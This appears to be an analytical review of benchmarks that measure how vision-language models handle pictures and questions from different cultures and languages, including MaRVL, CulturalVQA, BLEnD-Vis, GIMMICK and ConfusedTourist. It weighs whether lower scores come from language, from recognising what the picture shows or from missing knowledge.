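On MaRVL, Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, matched GPT-4V in English but scored 15 points lower in the other languages. Most of that loss looks like a language effect. The model scored 75.1% in Chinese, one of the two languages its developers mainly trained it on, but 60.5% in Tamil and 54.8% in Swahili. Nyandwi and colleagues found a smaller gap for Pangea-7B, which scored 87.0% in English and 78.7% in the other languages. CulturalPangea, their version with added cultural training, scored 89.0% and 80.3%. Both scores rose by about the same amount, so the training didn't narrow the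 gap.

Translation into English no longer works well as a control for the strongest models. It lowered GPT-4V's MaRVL score from 82.1% to 76.1%. In one example, Google Translate turned a Chinese word for green with a hint of cyan into "turquoise", and GPT-4V judged the Chinese statement correctly but the English one incorrectly. A reader who saw only the translated score might attribute a 5-point loss to the pictures, but the score on the original statements doesn't confirm that loss.

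For older models, the translated statements allow a rough check on the rate of progress. In the results that Yin, Gao and colleagues compiled, accuracy on translated MaRVL rose from 66.5% for ViLBERT to 73.5% for METER, a newer model. On NLVR2 it rose from 77.4% to 82.3%. Each gain removed a little over a fifth of the errors, so there is no sign of slower progress on MaRVL's pictures, even though both models had trained on NLVR2, which might have been expected to favour that test.

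### Ordinary questions about pictures from many places

MaRVL and GD-VCR use scenes chosen to be distinctive, whereas the test in *MaXM* consists mostly of generic questions about photographs from regions where people speak English, French, Hindi, Hebrew, Romanian, Thai or Chinese. A program generated most of the questions from picture descriptions, and native speakers corrected them and added more acceptable answers. In a sample of 100 English questions, Awal and colleagues classed 43% as about the scene in general, 20% as yes-or-no questions and another 20% as counting questions.

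If a photograph's location alone lowered scores, models should score poorly on pictures from India and Thailand. The scores below are for Google's PaLI, which was trained on VQAv2 in 13 languages, and Centurio Aya, a multilingual model from *Centurio*.

| Language of the region and the questions | PaLI | Centurio Aya |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| French | 46.4% | 45.1% |
| Hindi | 67.3% | 62.9% |
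| Hebrew | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Romanian | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Thai | 65.6% | 46.7% |
| Chinese | 46.9% | 31.6% |

Both models did best on the Hindi set and poorly on the French and Chinese sets, which a simple divide between the West and the rest would not predict. PaLI scored 11 points higher in Hindi than in English, a larger gap than chance would explain with about 300 questions in each set. A picture's location alone therefore doesn't lower scores by much when the questions are ordinary, though easier questions in Hindi could hide a moderate drop caused by the pictures, because each region has its own questions, language and list of accepted answers.

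Language, however, clearly affects scores on this test. PaLI and Centurio Aya are within a point of each other in English but 19 points apart on the same Thai questions. *Centurio* also compares versions of a smaller model, Phi 3.5, that differ in the languages of their training data. The version trained only on English data scored 53.0% on the English questions and averaged 9.2% in the other languages. The version trained on data in 100 languages scored 54.4% and 36.6%. Both were tested on the same pictures, so failure to produce the right language can look like failure to understand foreign pictures.

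### The language of a model's training text

A model's training text can also affect how it interprets pictures when the question is in English. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) first tested existing models on Western and East Asian material and divided the Western score by the East Asian one. Nearly all the models did better on the Western part of every task, and asking in Chinese didn't consistently reduce the difference.

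Their question-answering comparison is weak evidence on its own, because most of the Western questions come from A-OKVQA and the East Asian ones from CVQA, and the two datasets differ in question type as well as region. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of A-OKVQA's COCO pictures come from North America or Europe.

The second part of the study controls more variables. The researchers attached the same image encoder to two language models of equal size, one trained mostly on English text and the other on English and Chinese, and gave both the same picture training. The version trained on more Chinese text had a smaller Western advantage, even with English prompts. Both versions answered the same test questions, so differences between A-OKVQA and CVQA can't explain this result. The two language models came from different developers and may differ in other ways, and the Western advantage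 is a ratio, so it can also shrink because a model gets worse at the Western part. Still, the result suggests that part of the drop that seems to come from the pictures is due to missing knowledge that text could have supplied.

### What a change of language costs in late 2026

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MInfoVisQA*, measured the effect of language on current models with 128 charts and tables. They redrew each one in 24 languages and kept the numbers the same. In one setting the question stays in English and only the labels in the picture change. Going from English labels to the average of the other 23 languages had these effects:

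| Model | English labels | Other labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.8% | 81.3% | 1.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 82.5% | 4.2 points |
| Chart-R1 | 58.6% | 40.8% | 17.8 points |

All 25 models lost accuracy, but the best models lost little. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 4 points below its English score when the questions and answers were also in the other language. It got 85.2% in Swahili and 77.3% in Telugu, its weakest language. Kimi K3, a leading open model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 80.4% in this setting, but Kimi K3's best and worst languages were 20.3 points apart, compared with 7.8 for Gemini.

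Even the small losses may be overestimates. Both human reviewers were native Chinese speakers who used translation tools to check most other languages, so some errors attributed to the models may come from the charts.

Charts also contain no customs or unfamiliar objects, and translating a chart into Telugu doesn't change the data it shows. *MInfoVisQA* therefore can't show how well current models answer questions about photographs of a Telugu wedding. But if GPT-6 Astra scored 20 points lower on photographs of such weddings than on American ones, weak Telugu probably wouldn't explain most of the gap.

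## CulturalVQA: open questions, human scores and change over time

CulturalVQA, which Nayak, Awal and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024), has an English-speaking baseline and human scores, both of which CVQA lacks. CulturalVQA's 2,378 questions cover 11 countries, including the United States and Canada, and people from each country answered the questions about it.

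### Questions for insiders

The other nine countries are Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Iran, Nigeria, Rwanda and Turkey. Nayak and colleagues chose them to cover the cultural groups in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They took five of the 11 from the group the survey calls African-Islamic, because other tests tend to neglect it.

CulturalVQA's question writers were natives of the country or had lived there for at least 18 years. They looked at a picture and wrote a question that people from their own culture could answer easily and outsiders could not. VQAv2's writers were instead asked for questions that any human could answer. One CulturalVQA question asks for the name of an Ethiopian coffee pot (jebena), and another asks at which event Germans often serve a certain dish (Oktoberfest). About 44% of CulturalVQA's questions concern rituals and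 traditions, compared with 13% in CVQA.

The questions have no answer options. Between one and five people from the relevant country answered each question in a few words, using local names for local things, such as "naan" instead of "bread". GPT-4 compared each model's answer with theirs, using a version of LAVE that marks answers only as right or wrong and counts imprecise ones as wrong. Answering "rice" to a question about a festival dish might earn full marks on VQAv2 but would score zero here.

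The judge's verdicts matched people's on 79% of GPT-4o's answers, 76% of InternVL's and 73% of Gemini's. The human grading that the paper describes in detail covers only answers about India, where people accepted more answers than the judge did. The scores are therefore probably a little too low, and it is not known whether the judge is as accurate on Nigerian answers as on Indian ones. In one example, GPT-4o said that Turkish people drink tea from a tulip glass. The paper counts this as a failure because the human answer was "slim-waisted glass", though English speakers often describe the same glass as tulip-shaped.

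Nayak and colleagues first had GPT-4 write the questions. GPT-4 scored above 90% on that version for countries such as India and Germany, and an open model scored nearly as high, because a rough idea of what the picture showed was enough to answer correctly. They discarded that version and recruited human writers. On the final version, GPT-4o scores 70% for India and 62% for Germany. But GPT-4 also wrote SEA-VQA's questions, and GPT-4 Turbo answered only about 43% of them correctly, so the instructions to the writer probably matter more than whether the writer is a person or a model.

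The final questions require the picture. GPT-4 scored far lower without it, even when the prompt named the country or listed the objects that Google Lens, an image-recognition service, had identified in it.

The pictures come from English-language web pages about each country's customs, which favours things that people have already described in English. Pages in Amharic or Persian might have supplied less familiar customs and made the test harder for the models.

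### Scores for 11 countries

GPT-4o scored highest of the models tested, averaging 61.4% across the 11 countries. InternVL 1.5, the best open model, averaged 46.2%, and LLaVA-1.5 averaged 32.8%.

| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4% | 52.5% | 40.4% |
| Canada | 72.0% | 67.5% | 50.5% |
| India | 69.7% | 53.9% | 34.8% |
| USA | 66.8% | 71.4% | 58.8% |
| China | 65.2% | 53.0% | 26.1% |
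| Germany | 61.5% | 48.7% | 41.0% |
| Turkey | 59.9% | 41.4% | 24.5% |
| Iran | 57.4% | 30.4% | 18.3% |
| Ethiopia | 56.4% | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| Rwanda | 46.4% | 28.7% | 19.3% |
| Nigeria | 43.3% | 33.9% | 22.8% |

InternVL scores 5 points higher than GPT-4o on the American questions, a lead small enough to be chance, but 30 points lower on the Ethiopian questions. A developer who tested both models only on American culture would have thought them about equal. The comparison between CVQA and VQAv2 didn't show whether harder questions of any kind would have separated the models just as well. CulturalVQA uses the same instructions and scoring for every country, so its results are better evidence that a geographically narrow test can hide large differences between models.

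LLaVA-1.5's scores also help explain its drop from VQAv2 to culturally diverse tests. The 7B version of the model scores 78.5% on VQAv2. On CulturalVQA, LLaVA-1.5 averages 55% for the United States and Canada, and 26% for the eight countries other than those two and Germany. The 24-point drop from VQAv2 to the United States and Canada must come from the change of task, scoring and training data, not from unfamiliarity with non-Western countries. The further 28-point drop to the other eight countries may come from unfamiliar cultures, though it also includes any difference in difficulty between the countries' questions.

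GPT-4o scores higher on Brazil and India than on Germany, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between Western and non-Western countries. But Germany's place in the ranking means little. Every German score in the paper is a multiple of 1/39, so there are probably only about 39 German questions, which gives GPT-4o's score on them a margin of error of about 15 points. Brazil's 10-point lead over the United States is more reliable, because by the same estimate each country has at least 200 questions. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the Brazilian questions often need only a rough understanding of the picture. GPT-4 also did exceptionally well on them when it had only the list of objects from Google Lens.

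How the researchers recruited their writers may also have affected the ranking. They began on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but it had almost no willing workers outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil, so they turned to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and Masakhane, an African organisation for language technology. GPT-4o scored highest on the four countries where Mechanical Turk could supply workers. Nayak and colleagues found it harder to give those workers timely feedback, and discarded much of their work because it didn't follow the guidelines. If the questions they kept were still somewhat easier than those for the other countries, even a model that knew all 11 countries equally well would score highest on these four. But countries with many English-speaking online workers probably also appear more often in training data, which would produce the same ranking.

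Not knowing what kind of answer was expected doesn't explain the low scores. Adding one worked example per country to the prompt raised GPT-4o's scores by 3 to 8 points for Germany, Ethiopia and Nigeria, but lowered or barely changed them for Brazil, China, India and Rwanda. For Germany, 8 points is about three questions.

### Comparing models with people from the same country

Nayak and colleagues calculated human scores from the 1,455 questions that had at least three human answers. On each question, the judge scored every person's answer against the other people's answers, as it would score a model's. The average score was 56% for Rwanda, 62% for Nigeria and above 80% for Iran.

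Low scores don't necessarily mean that people lacked knowledge. One question asked for the local name of what people in a Nigerian picture were beating, and the answers were "Ìlù", "Igba" and "drums". Ìlù is a drum in Yoruba culture and Igba is a drum in Igbo culture, so the answers probably depended on where each person came from. For Rwanda, many disagreements were about places. For example, three people named three different districts when asked where more of the crops in a picture grow.

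A model that knew as much as a typical Rwandan annotator would therefore score only about 56% for Rwanda. The gap between a model's score and local people's score shows what the model is missing better than the gap between its raw scores for two countries. Vague questions and competing names lower both human and model scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of their effect.

The table gives this gap for seven of the countries. For Iran, Nigeria and Rwanda, it is the difference between the reported scores. For the other four, the paper reports the gap, and the human score is calculated from it. All the figures are approximate because the human scores cover only some of the questions.

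| Country | GPT-4o | People from the country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 57% | above 80% | more than 22 points |
| Nigeria | 43% | 62% | 18 points |
| India | 70% | above 82% | more than 13 points |
| Rwanda | 46% | 56% | 10 points |
| Canada | 72% | below 79% | less than 7 points |
| USA | 67% | below 74% | less than 7 points |
| Brazil | 76% | about 78% | about 2 points |

The gap is also above 13 points for Turkey and Ethiopia. GPT-4o scored below people in every country.

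Comparing GPT-4o with local people gives a different result from its raw scores for several countries. Its raw score is 3 points higher for India than for the United States, but it trails Indians by much more than it trails Americans. Its raw score for Iran is 9 points lower than for the United States, but the gap between the model and local people is at least 15 points wider in Iran. For Rwanda, by contrast, the raw score is 20 points lower than for the United States, but at least half of that difference reflects weaker agreement among the Rwandan annotators.

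Across the 11 countries, GPT-4o's scores correlate with the human scores at 0.75, so it tends to do worse where people agree less. For the open models the correlation is only 0.1 to 0.4, so human disagreement explains little of the 45-point difference between InternVL's American and Ethiopian scores. Eleven countries are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the lower correlations are consistent with open models in 2024 having learned much less about some countries.

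The true gaps between models and people may be wider than the human scores suggest, because a model's answer can match any of the human answers, while a person's answer can match only those of the other people. There were also few annotators, with four each for Iran, Ethiopia and Turkey. Four Iranians from similar backgrounds might agree more often than Iranians in general, which would exaggerate the gap for Iran.

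Nobody measured how well outsiders do, either. The question writers aimed for questions that foreigners couldn't answer, but without scores for Germans on the Iranian questions, for example, there is no evidence that they succeeded. GPT-4o may well know more about both Iran and Germany than most foreigners do. The human comparison sets a higher standard because the model has to match local people in 11 countries.

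### Question length as a measure of difficulty

Nayak and colleagues also tested whether harder questions explain the low scores for some countries. They used the average length of a country's questions as a proxy for difficulty, assuming that short questions ask for direct knowledge and longer ones need a more subtle understanding. For most models, length and accuracy were only weakly correlated across countries. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the correlation was −0.52 on average, so countries with longer questions tended to have lower scores. They discounted this correlation because average length hardly varies among most of the countries, and concluded that question length isn't a significant cause of the differences.

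That may be true of length, but length is a poor measure of difficulty. The paper includes the question "Which planet is the above animal compared with?", about a cow in Indian culture. GPT-4o answered Jupiter, and the human answer was Earth. A longer question, which would count as harder if judged by length, asks for which holiday season some items in a picture are popular, and the answer is Christmas.

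If lengths are nearly equal everywhere, they also can't reveal differences in difficulty, however large. With only 11 countries, even a correlation of −0.52 could be due to chance. The human scores are a much better check, and the researchers' remark about the Brazilian questions suggests that difficulty varies between countries.

A second check was whether countries with more human answers per question had higher scores, since a model is more likely to match one of five answers than a single one. They didn't, which at least makes it unlikely that the scoring method favoured them.

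### Celebrations, customs and clothing

The CulturalVQA paper is inconsistent about which subjects are hard. According to the abstract and conclusion, models do better on clothing, rituals and traditions than on food and drink. But the introduction lists clothing among the closed models' weak subjects, which fits GPT-4o's scores of about 55% on clothing and 63% on rituals. The abstract is right about InternVL, whose best subject was clothing. These results therefore don't support a general claim about how well models handle clothing.

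GPT-4o's accuracy varied more with the kind of question than with the subject. In the rituals category, it correctly answered 87% of questions about celebrations but 59% of those about beliefs and customs. On clothing, it scored 77% on questions about where people wear something and 40% on questions about associated customs. The figures for individual question types are uncertain because GPT-4 sorted the questions and some types contain few of them. People scored between 71% and 75% on all five subjects, which suggests that the subjects were about equally hard for those who knew the culture.

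InternVL did better on CulturalVQA's questions about clothing than on those about food, although food appears to be much more common in its training data. Nayak and colleagues searched for the benchmark's answers in 1.3 million examples from LAION, a collection of web pictures and captions used to train InternVL. After adjusting for the number of answers per subject, food accounted for 46.6% of the matches and clothing for 6.5%. Counting exact words is a crude method, because a caption can contain "tea" without teaching a model anything about a tea ceremony. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more pictures of a subject will raise scores on it.

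Training in more languages didn't help by itself either. The multilingual model mBLIP, which is built on the English model BLIP-2, averaged 24.5%, compared with 36.4% for BLIP-2. All the questions were in English, and the two models used different language models, so better multilingual training might still help.

### Whether the other countries caught up

Nayak and colleagues chart scores by release date and describe a "steep upward trend" for non-Western cultures since January 2024. This suggests that progress has not been slower outside the West, but the chart covers only five models. The averages below treat the United States, Canada and Germany as Western and give each country equal weight.

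| Model in the chart | Weights | Western countries | Other eight countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | open | 50.1% | 26.3% | 24 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | open | 58.0% | 30.5% | 27 points |
| InternVL 1.5 | open | 62.5% | 40.1% | 22 points |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | closed | 58.8% | 50.8% | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | closed | 66.8% | 59.3% | 7 points |

From LLaVA-1.5 to GPT-4o, scores rose by 17 points for the Western countries and 33 points for the others. Nearly all of the narrowing of the gap came between InternVL, the last open model in the chart, and Gemini, the first closed one. Within each group of models, the gains were about equal. Western countries gained 12 points and the others 14 across the three open models, and 8 and 9 points between the two closed ones.

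The order of the models in the chart makes the trend look smoother than it was. The chart places Gemini after LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL, which came out in January and April 2024, but Google had already described the Gemini 1.0 family in 2023. In order of release, the gap is small for Gemini, large for the two open models that followed, and small again for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out shortly after GPT-4o and isn't in the chart, has a gap of 12 points.

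Comparing BLIP-2, another model outside the chart, with InternVL gives better evidence that scores for non-Western countries are catching up, because both models are open. BLIP-2, from early 2023, averaged 57.5% for the Western countries and 28.4% for the rest. InternVL's averages were 5 points higher for the Western countries and 12 points higher for the rest.

Some of this difference probably comes from a ceiling on the Western scores. Americans score below 74% on the American questions. BLIP-2 had already reached 62.8% on them, and InternVL, at 71.4%, had little left to gain. For Iran, where people score above 80%, BLIP-2 started at 19.1%, which left over 60 points to gain. So one would expect Iran's score to rise faster, in points, even if developers gave Iran no special attention.

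These results are evidence against a lasting tendency for models to improve more slowly on non-Western countries. From LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-NeXT, the Western average rose more (8 points, compared with 4 for non-Western countries), but the next open model reversed this. All these models were released within about a year and a half, and Germany, with about 39 questions, makes up a third of each Western average, so the data can't settle whether the rest of the world was catching up or only keeping pace.

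### Newer models and related tests

The published CulturalVQA scores by country appear to stop at models from mid-2024, so it is unknown whether current models have reached the human scores for Iran or Nigeria. GPT-4o was already within 7 points of the human scores for the United States and Canada, and newer models have probably reached them.

Once models score nearly as well as local people in every country, raw scores will be misleading in a new way. A model that matched human scores everywhere would still score about 27 points lower for Rwanda than for India, and reporting only its accuracy would make this gap look like a serious bias. As on VQAv2, a model could also score above the human average by learning which answer most people give.

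Later research offers some indirect evidence of improvement. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested recent leading models on existing multicultural benchmarks and reported that they had improved collectively. In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about what people in images think or feel, with some of the images taken from CulturalVQA. The best of the ten models they tested scored 93.88%, although the newer ones have only 6 to 8 billion parameters.

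This doesn't mean that small models now do better on CulturalVQA than GPT-4o did. A model can often judge that someone at a festival is happy without knowing what the festival is called. GPT-4.1 also helped write the questions, and Al Nazi and colleagues suspect models gain points by choosing the most positive description. GPT-4 scored more than 90% on the discarded version of CulturalVQA, which shows how easy such questions can be.

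Scores on open-ended questions about African countries were still low in *Afri-MCQA* (2026), which has separate question sets for different language communities. With questions in English, the highest model score was 44% on the set for Amharic speakers in Ethiopia and 33% on the set for Rwanda. GPT-4o scored 56% and 46% for the same two countries on CulturalVQA, but the tests use different questions and scoring rules, so these results can't show whether models have improved since then. Within Nigeria, the highest scores were 45% on the Yoruba set, 31% on the Igbo set and 17% on the Hausa set. Differences in question difficulty may explain part of this gap, but CulturalVQA would hide it because it gives Nigeria a single score.

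## BLEnD-Vis, GIMMICK and ConfusedTourist: is the failure in seeing or in knowing?

GD-VCR tried to separate failures of recognition from missing knowledge, but had too few questions to do so conclusively. Only a failure of recognition is clearly visual, and scores on CVQA and CulturalVQA don't separate the two causes.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues describe a way to tell failures of seeing from failures of knowing. They ask the model whether the picture shows a given thing, such as a pale tussock moth, and then repeat the question with three wrong names. If the model answers yes to the right name and no to the wrong ones, it has recognised the moth. If it still answers wrongly when asked where the moth lives, they ask again with the name in the question. A correct answer now means the model had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture,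 and a wrong one suggests it lacks the fact. They tested this on celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings and wildlife, and found failures both before and after recognition. No cultural test uses the whole procedure, but several use parts of it.

### The same fact in three forms

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, started from a text-only collection of everyday facts from 16 regions, such as what small children eat as a snack. GPT-4o selected question templates whose answers a picture can show, which left 313 after checks. Each fact became a multiple-choice question in three forms:

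| Form | Example | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which snack is common among preschool children in West Java? | toast, candy, mashed potato rice, jelly |
| Reworded | Where is jelly a common snack for preschool children? | Greece, North Korea, Assam, West Java |
| With a picture | The reworded question, with "this snack" and a picture in place of "jelly" | the same four places |

The last two forms differ only in whether the model gets a word or a picture. The picture raised the average score of 12 models by 18 points, when it should have lowered their scores if they mainly had trouble seeing.

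| Model | Original | Reworded | With a picture | Last two both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 63.4% | 92.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.9% | 57.3% | 86.0% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 58.5% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.2% | 54.7% | 64.1% | 42.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 54.3% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Average of 12 models | 54.0% | 52.0% | 69.8% | 42.2% |

The pictures probably gave away the region. An image generator made all 4,916 of them from prompts that named the item and the country. One question asks where chess is the most popular sport played without a ball. Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose North Korea when given the text and Greece, the correct answer, when given the picture. Chess looks much the same everywhere, so the useful clue was probably in the surroundings. GPT-4o's scores suggest this happened often. It got about 85% of the questions right with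 the picture that it had got wrong in the reworded text form.

Tan and colleagues checked the generated pictures against real photographs of 100 of the facts. Three models averaged 76.3% on the photographs and 74.7% on the generated pictures, so the generator didn't make the questions unusually easy. But annotators had searched for photographs that best represented each concept, and these may contain the same local clues as the generated pictures. Cropping every picture to the snack or the chessboard would test recognition better.

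BLEnD-Vis also takes the low share of questions that models answer correctly in both forms, as reworded text and with a picture, as a sign that they connect text and vision poorly. GPT-4o answered 60.8% correctly in both forms, close to the maximum of 63.4% set by its score on the reworded text. Nearly all of its inconsistency therefore comes from questions it answered correctly only with a picture.

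Rewording the question had a large effect on the differences between regions:

| Region | Original | Reworded | With a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| United Kingdom | 66.0% | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

The gap between the United States and North Korea grew from 15 points to 42, although the facts and the language stayed the same. Tan and colleagues suggest that models default to well-documented regions when uncertain. A model that guesses "US" whenever it can will do well on American questions without having learned more about America. This guessing doesn't help on the original form, where the options are snacks and sports instead of places, so that form is the best of the three for comparing knowledge. It still shows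 a 22-point gap between the United Kingdom and Ethiopia, which can't be visual because the form has no pictures.

Four models were trained on the reworded text questions and then tested on picture questions about different facts. Their average score on the picture questions rose from 70.6% before training to 86.7% after, and PaliGemma2's rose from 52.7% to 92.6%. The training can't have taught PaliGemma2 the facts in the test, so its low initial score was mostly due to something other than missing knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with this kind of question.

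### What naming the country adds

In *GIMMICK*, Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) measured how much a hint about location helped models. They used 728 traditions from 144 countries on UNESCO's lists of intangible heritage, such as the making of Kyrgyz felt hats. They tested 31 models, 11 of them text-only. The six tasks were answering questions about pictures, answering questions about ten-second video clips, choosing a tradition's region, choosing its country, naming it and describing it.

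For the picture task, GPT-4o drafted questions from UNESCO's descriptions, and annotators from all six UNESCO world regions kept 2,233 of them. An answer counts as correct only if it begins with the reference answer. The table shows the scores with and without the country's name in the prompt.

| Region | GPT-4o, no hint | GPT-4o, country named | 20 models, no hint | 20 models, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
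| Western Europe and North America | 31.6% | 41.1% | 17.6% | 21.9% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 29.9% | 36.6% | 13.5% | 17.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 26.8% | 42.9% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| Arab states | 25.7% | 39.2% | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 23.2% | 30.3% | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 17.4% | 32.5% | 6.9% | 12.1% |

GPT-4o's score on the African questions almost doubled when it was given the country. The country's name is rarely the answer, so the model must already have had some relevant knowledge that it didn't use when given only the picture. This points to a failure of recognition. But the hint also makes guessing easier. A model shown a felt hat and told that the picture comes from Kyrgyzstan can answer "ak-kalpak", the best-known Kyrgyz hat, without recognising this one. The 15-point gain is therefore an upper estimate of the share of African questions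 that GPT-4o failed only because it didn't recognise where the picture was from.

The hint helps everywhere but leaves most of the regional difference in place. Schneider and colleagues emphasise that it helps most where models are weakest, which is true of relative gains. In percentage points, the gap between the Western and African questions fell from 14 to 9 for GPT-4o, but only from 10.7 to 9.8 for the average of the 20 models, and it grew from 14 to 17 for Qwen2-VL-72B. The drop for GPT-4o could be chance, since the percentages imply only about 285 Western and 397 African questions. When GPT-4o graded the answers and gave partial credit, its own gap fell from 16.7 to 15.4.

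When the country was named, GPT-4o still failed 63% of all the questions. It may have lacked the relevant facts, worded the answer differently from the reference, or still not recognised the tradition. Naming the tradition in the question, as Vo and colleagues do, would help separate these causes.

Choosing the country was much easier, with large models scoring around 90% and little difference between regions. But some titles give the answer away, such as "Sodai straw garden making in Lithuania". Models did worse with only the pictures, so the high scores are weak evidence that models can identify a tradition's country from pictures alone.

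The description task also suggests that training a model to process images can make it lose some of the information it learned from text. Given only the names of traditions from Asia and the Pacific, the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 50.6 out of 100 and the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B scored 40.0. The version numbers suggest that the language model is newer, which may explain part of the difference.

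### Concepts that models know by name but not by sight

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a visual failure. The researchers collected 3,216 pictures from 14 regions, covering 1,090 concepts such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. Models had to define each concept from its name and name it from a picture. Models also answered factual questions in two versions, one that named the concept and one that showed a picture and used a phrase such as "this wind instrument".

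| Model | Defines it from the name | Names it from a picture | Facts, with the name | Facts, with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |

GPT-5.2 could define nine in ten of these concepts but scored only 44.6 when it had to name them from pictures. However, a rough definition is easier to give than an exact name. The factual questions make a fairer comparison, because the required answer is the same whether the question names the concept or shows a picture of it. On these, GPT-5.2 scored 27.5 points lower with the picture. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Nikandrou and colleagues had removed the picture questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture. They did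 no such filtering for the open models, which lost between 8 and 19 points.

Larger models improved much more on the text task than on the picture task. From the 4-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the definition score rose by 21 points and the picture-naming score by less than 2. These models differ in size, not generation, so the comparison doesn't measure progress over time. But it does show that a developer could teach a model much more about the world's instruments and dishes without making it much better at recognising them.

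Multiple-choice questions hide part of this problem, because picking a name from a short list is far easier than producing it unaided. In tests that Irawan and colleagues ran on WorldCuisines, a collection of questions about food, GPT-5 chose the right name for 92.7% of dishes, a score that can make recognition look nearly solved.

*Tanawpamana* shows how much models' scores depend on the wrong options they are given. It has one picture of each of 499 Philippine heritage sites. In the easy recognition questions, the wrong options are different kinds of site from the answer, such as a bridge and a fort when the answer is a church. In the hard ones, all the options are the same kind of site. All seven models scored between 90% and 99% on the easy questions. On the hard ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.9%, and the others, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored between 58.5% and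 69.4%. These are the companies' smaller models, so the results don't show what their best ones can do.

The knowledge questions cover a site's history, location and official status. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 66.1% on these tasks, the open model Llama 4 Maverick 66.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 60.8%. Gemini again did best on every task. One question, which of four parts of the country a site is in, has two versions, one giving the site's name and the other its picture. Gemini scored 91.2% with the name and 83.6% with the picture, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored 24 points lower with the picture. In the mistakes that *Tanawpamana* examined, Gemini had usually confused the site with another one and given the other site's location.

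These results don't show that the difficulty is specific to unfamiliar cultures. Vo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered "Where is Tom Cruise from?" better than the same question about "this actor" with a photograph. If there were a cultural effect, performance would drop more when a picture replaced the name of the nadaswaram than when one replaced the name of the oboe. Neither study can test this, because neither includes a matched set of familiar Western objects.

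### A misleading flag

A model can also recognise something and still give the wrong answer because another part of the picture suggests a different one. ConfusedTourist, a test by Irawan and colleagues, has 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. Models had to name each item and its country of origin. The researchers then added another country's flag, one of its landmarks, or both. In one version they pasted small pictures into the corners, and in the other an image generator placed the item in a new scene.

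Pasted pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 points across all models and cues, and generated scenes lowered it by 17.3. Flags lowered accuracy more than landmarks did, especially flags of nearby countries. The table shows accuracy on the country of origin when the flag came from the closest country in the set and, for pasted flags, the share of wrong answers that named the flag's country.

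| Model | No added cue | Flag pasted on | Generated scene with flag | Wrong answers that followed the pasted flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 66.7% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 63.4% | 35.1% | 27.0% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 31.3% | 19.4% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 34.1% | 24.2% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 31.4% | 24.2% | 85.4% |
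| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 19.4% | 14.7% | 95.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 25.5% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 63.1% |

Missing knowledge can't explain why pasting in a flag lowers accuracy, since the item itself is unchanged. Generated scenes are less clear evidence, because the generator may also have altered the dish or garment.

The stronger models relied on more than the flag. With the flag of a distant country, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.5%, almost as well as with no flag. It seems to have used the flag mainly to choose among countries that already looked plausible. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, fell from 44.9% to 10.4% with a distant flag. Irawan and colleagues report no significant benefit from reasoning, but in their results a nearby flag lowered GPT-5's score by about 17 points at high reasoning effort and 28 at minimal effort.

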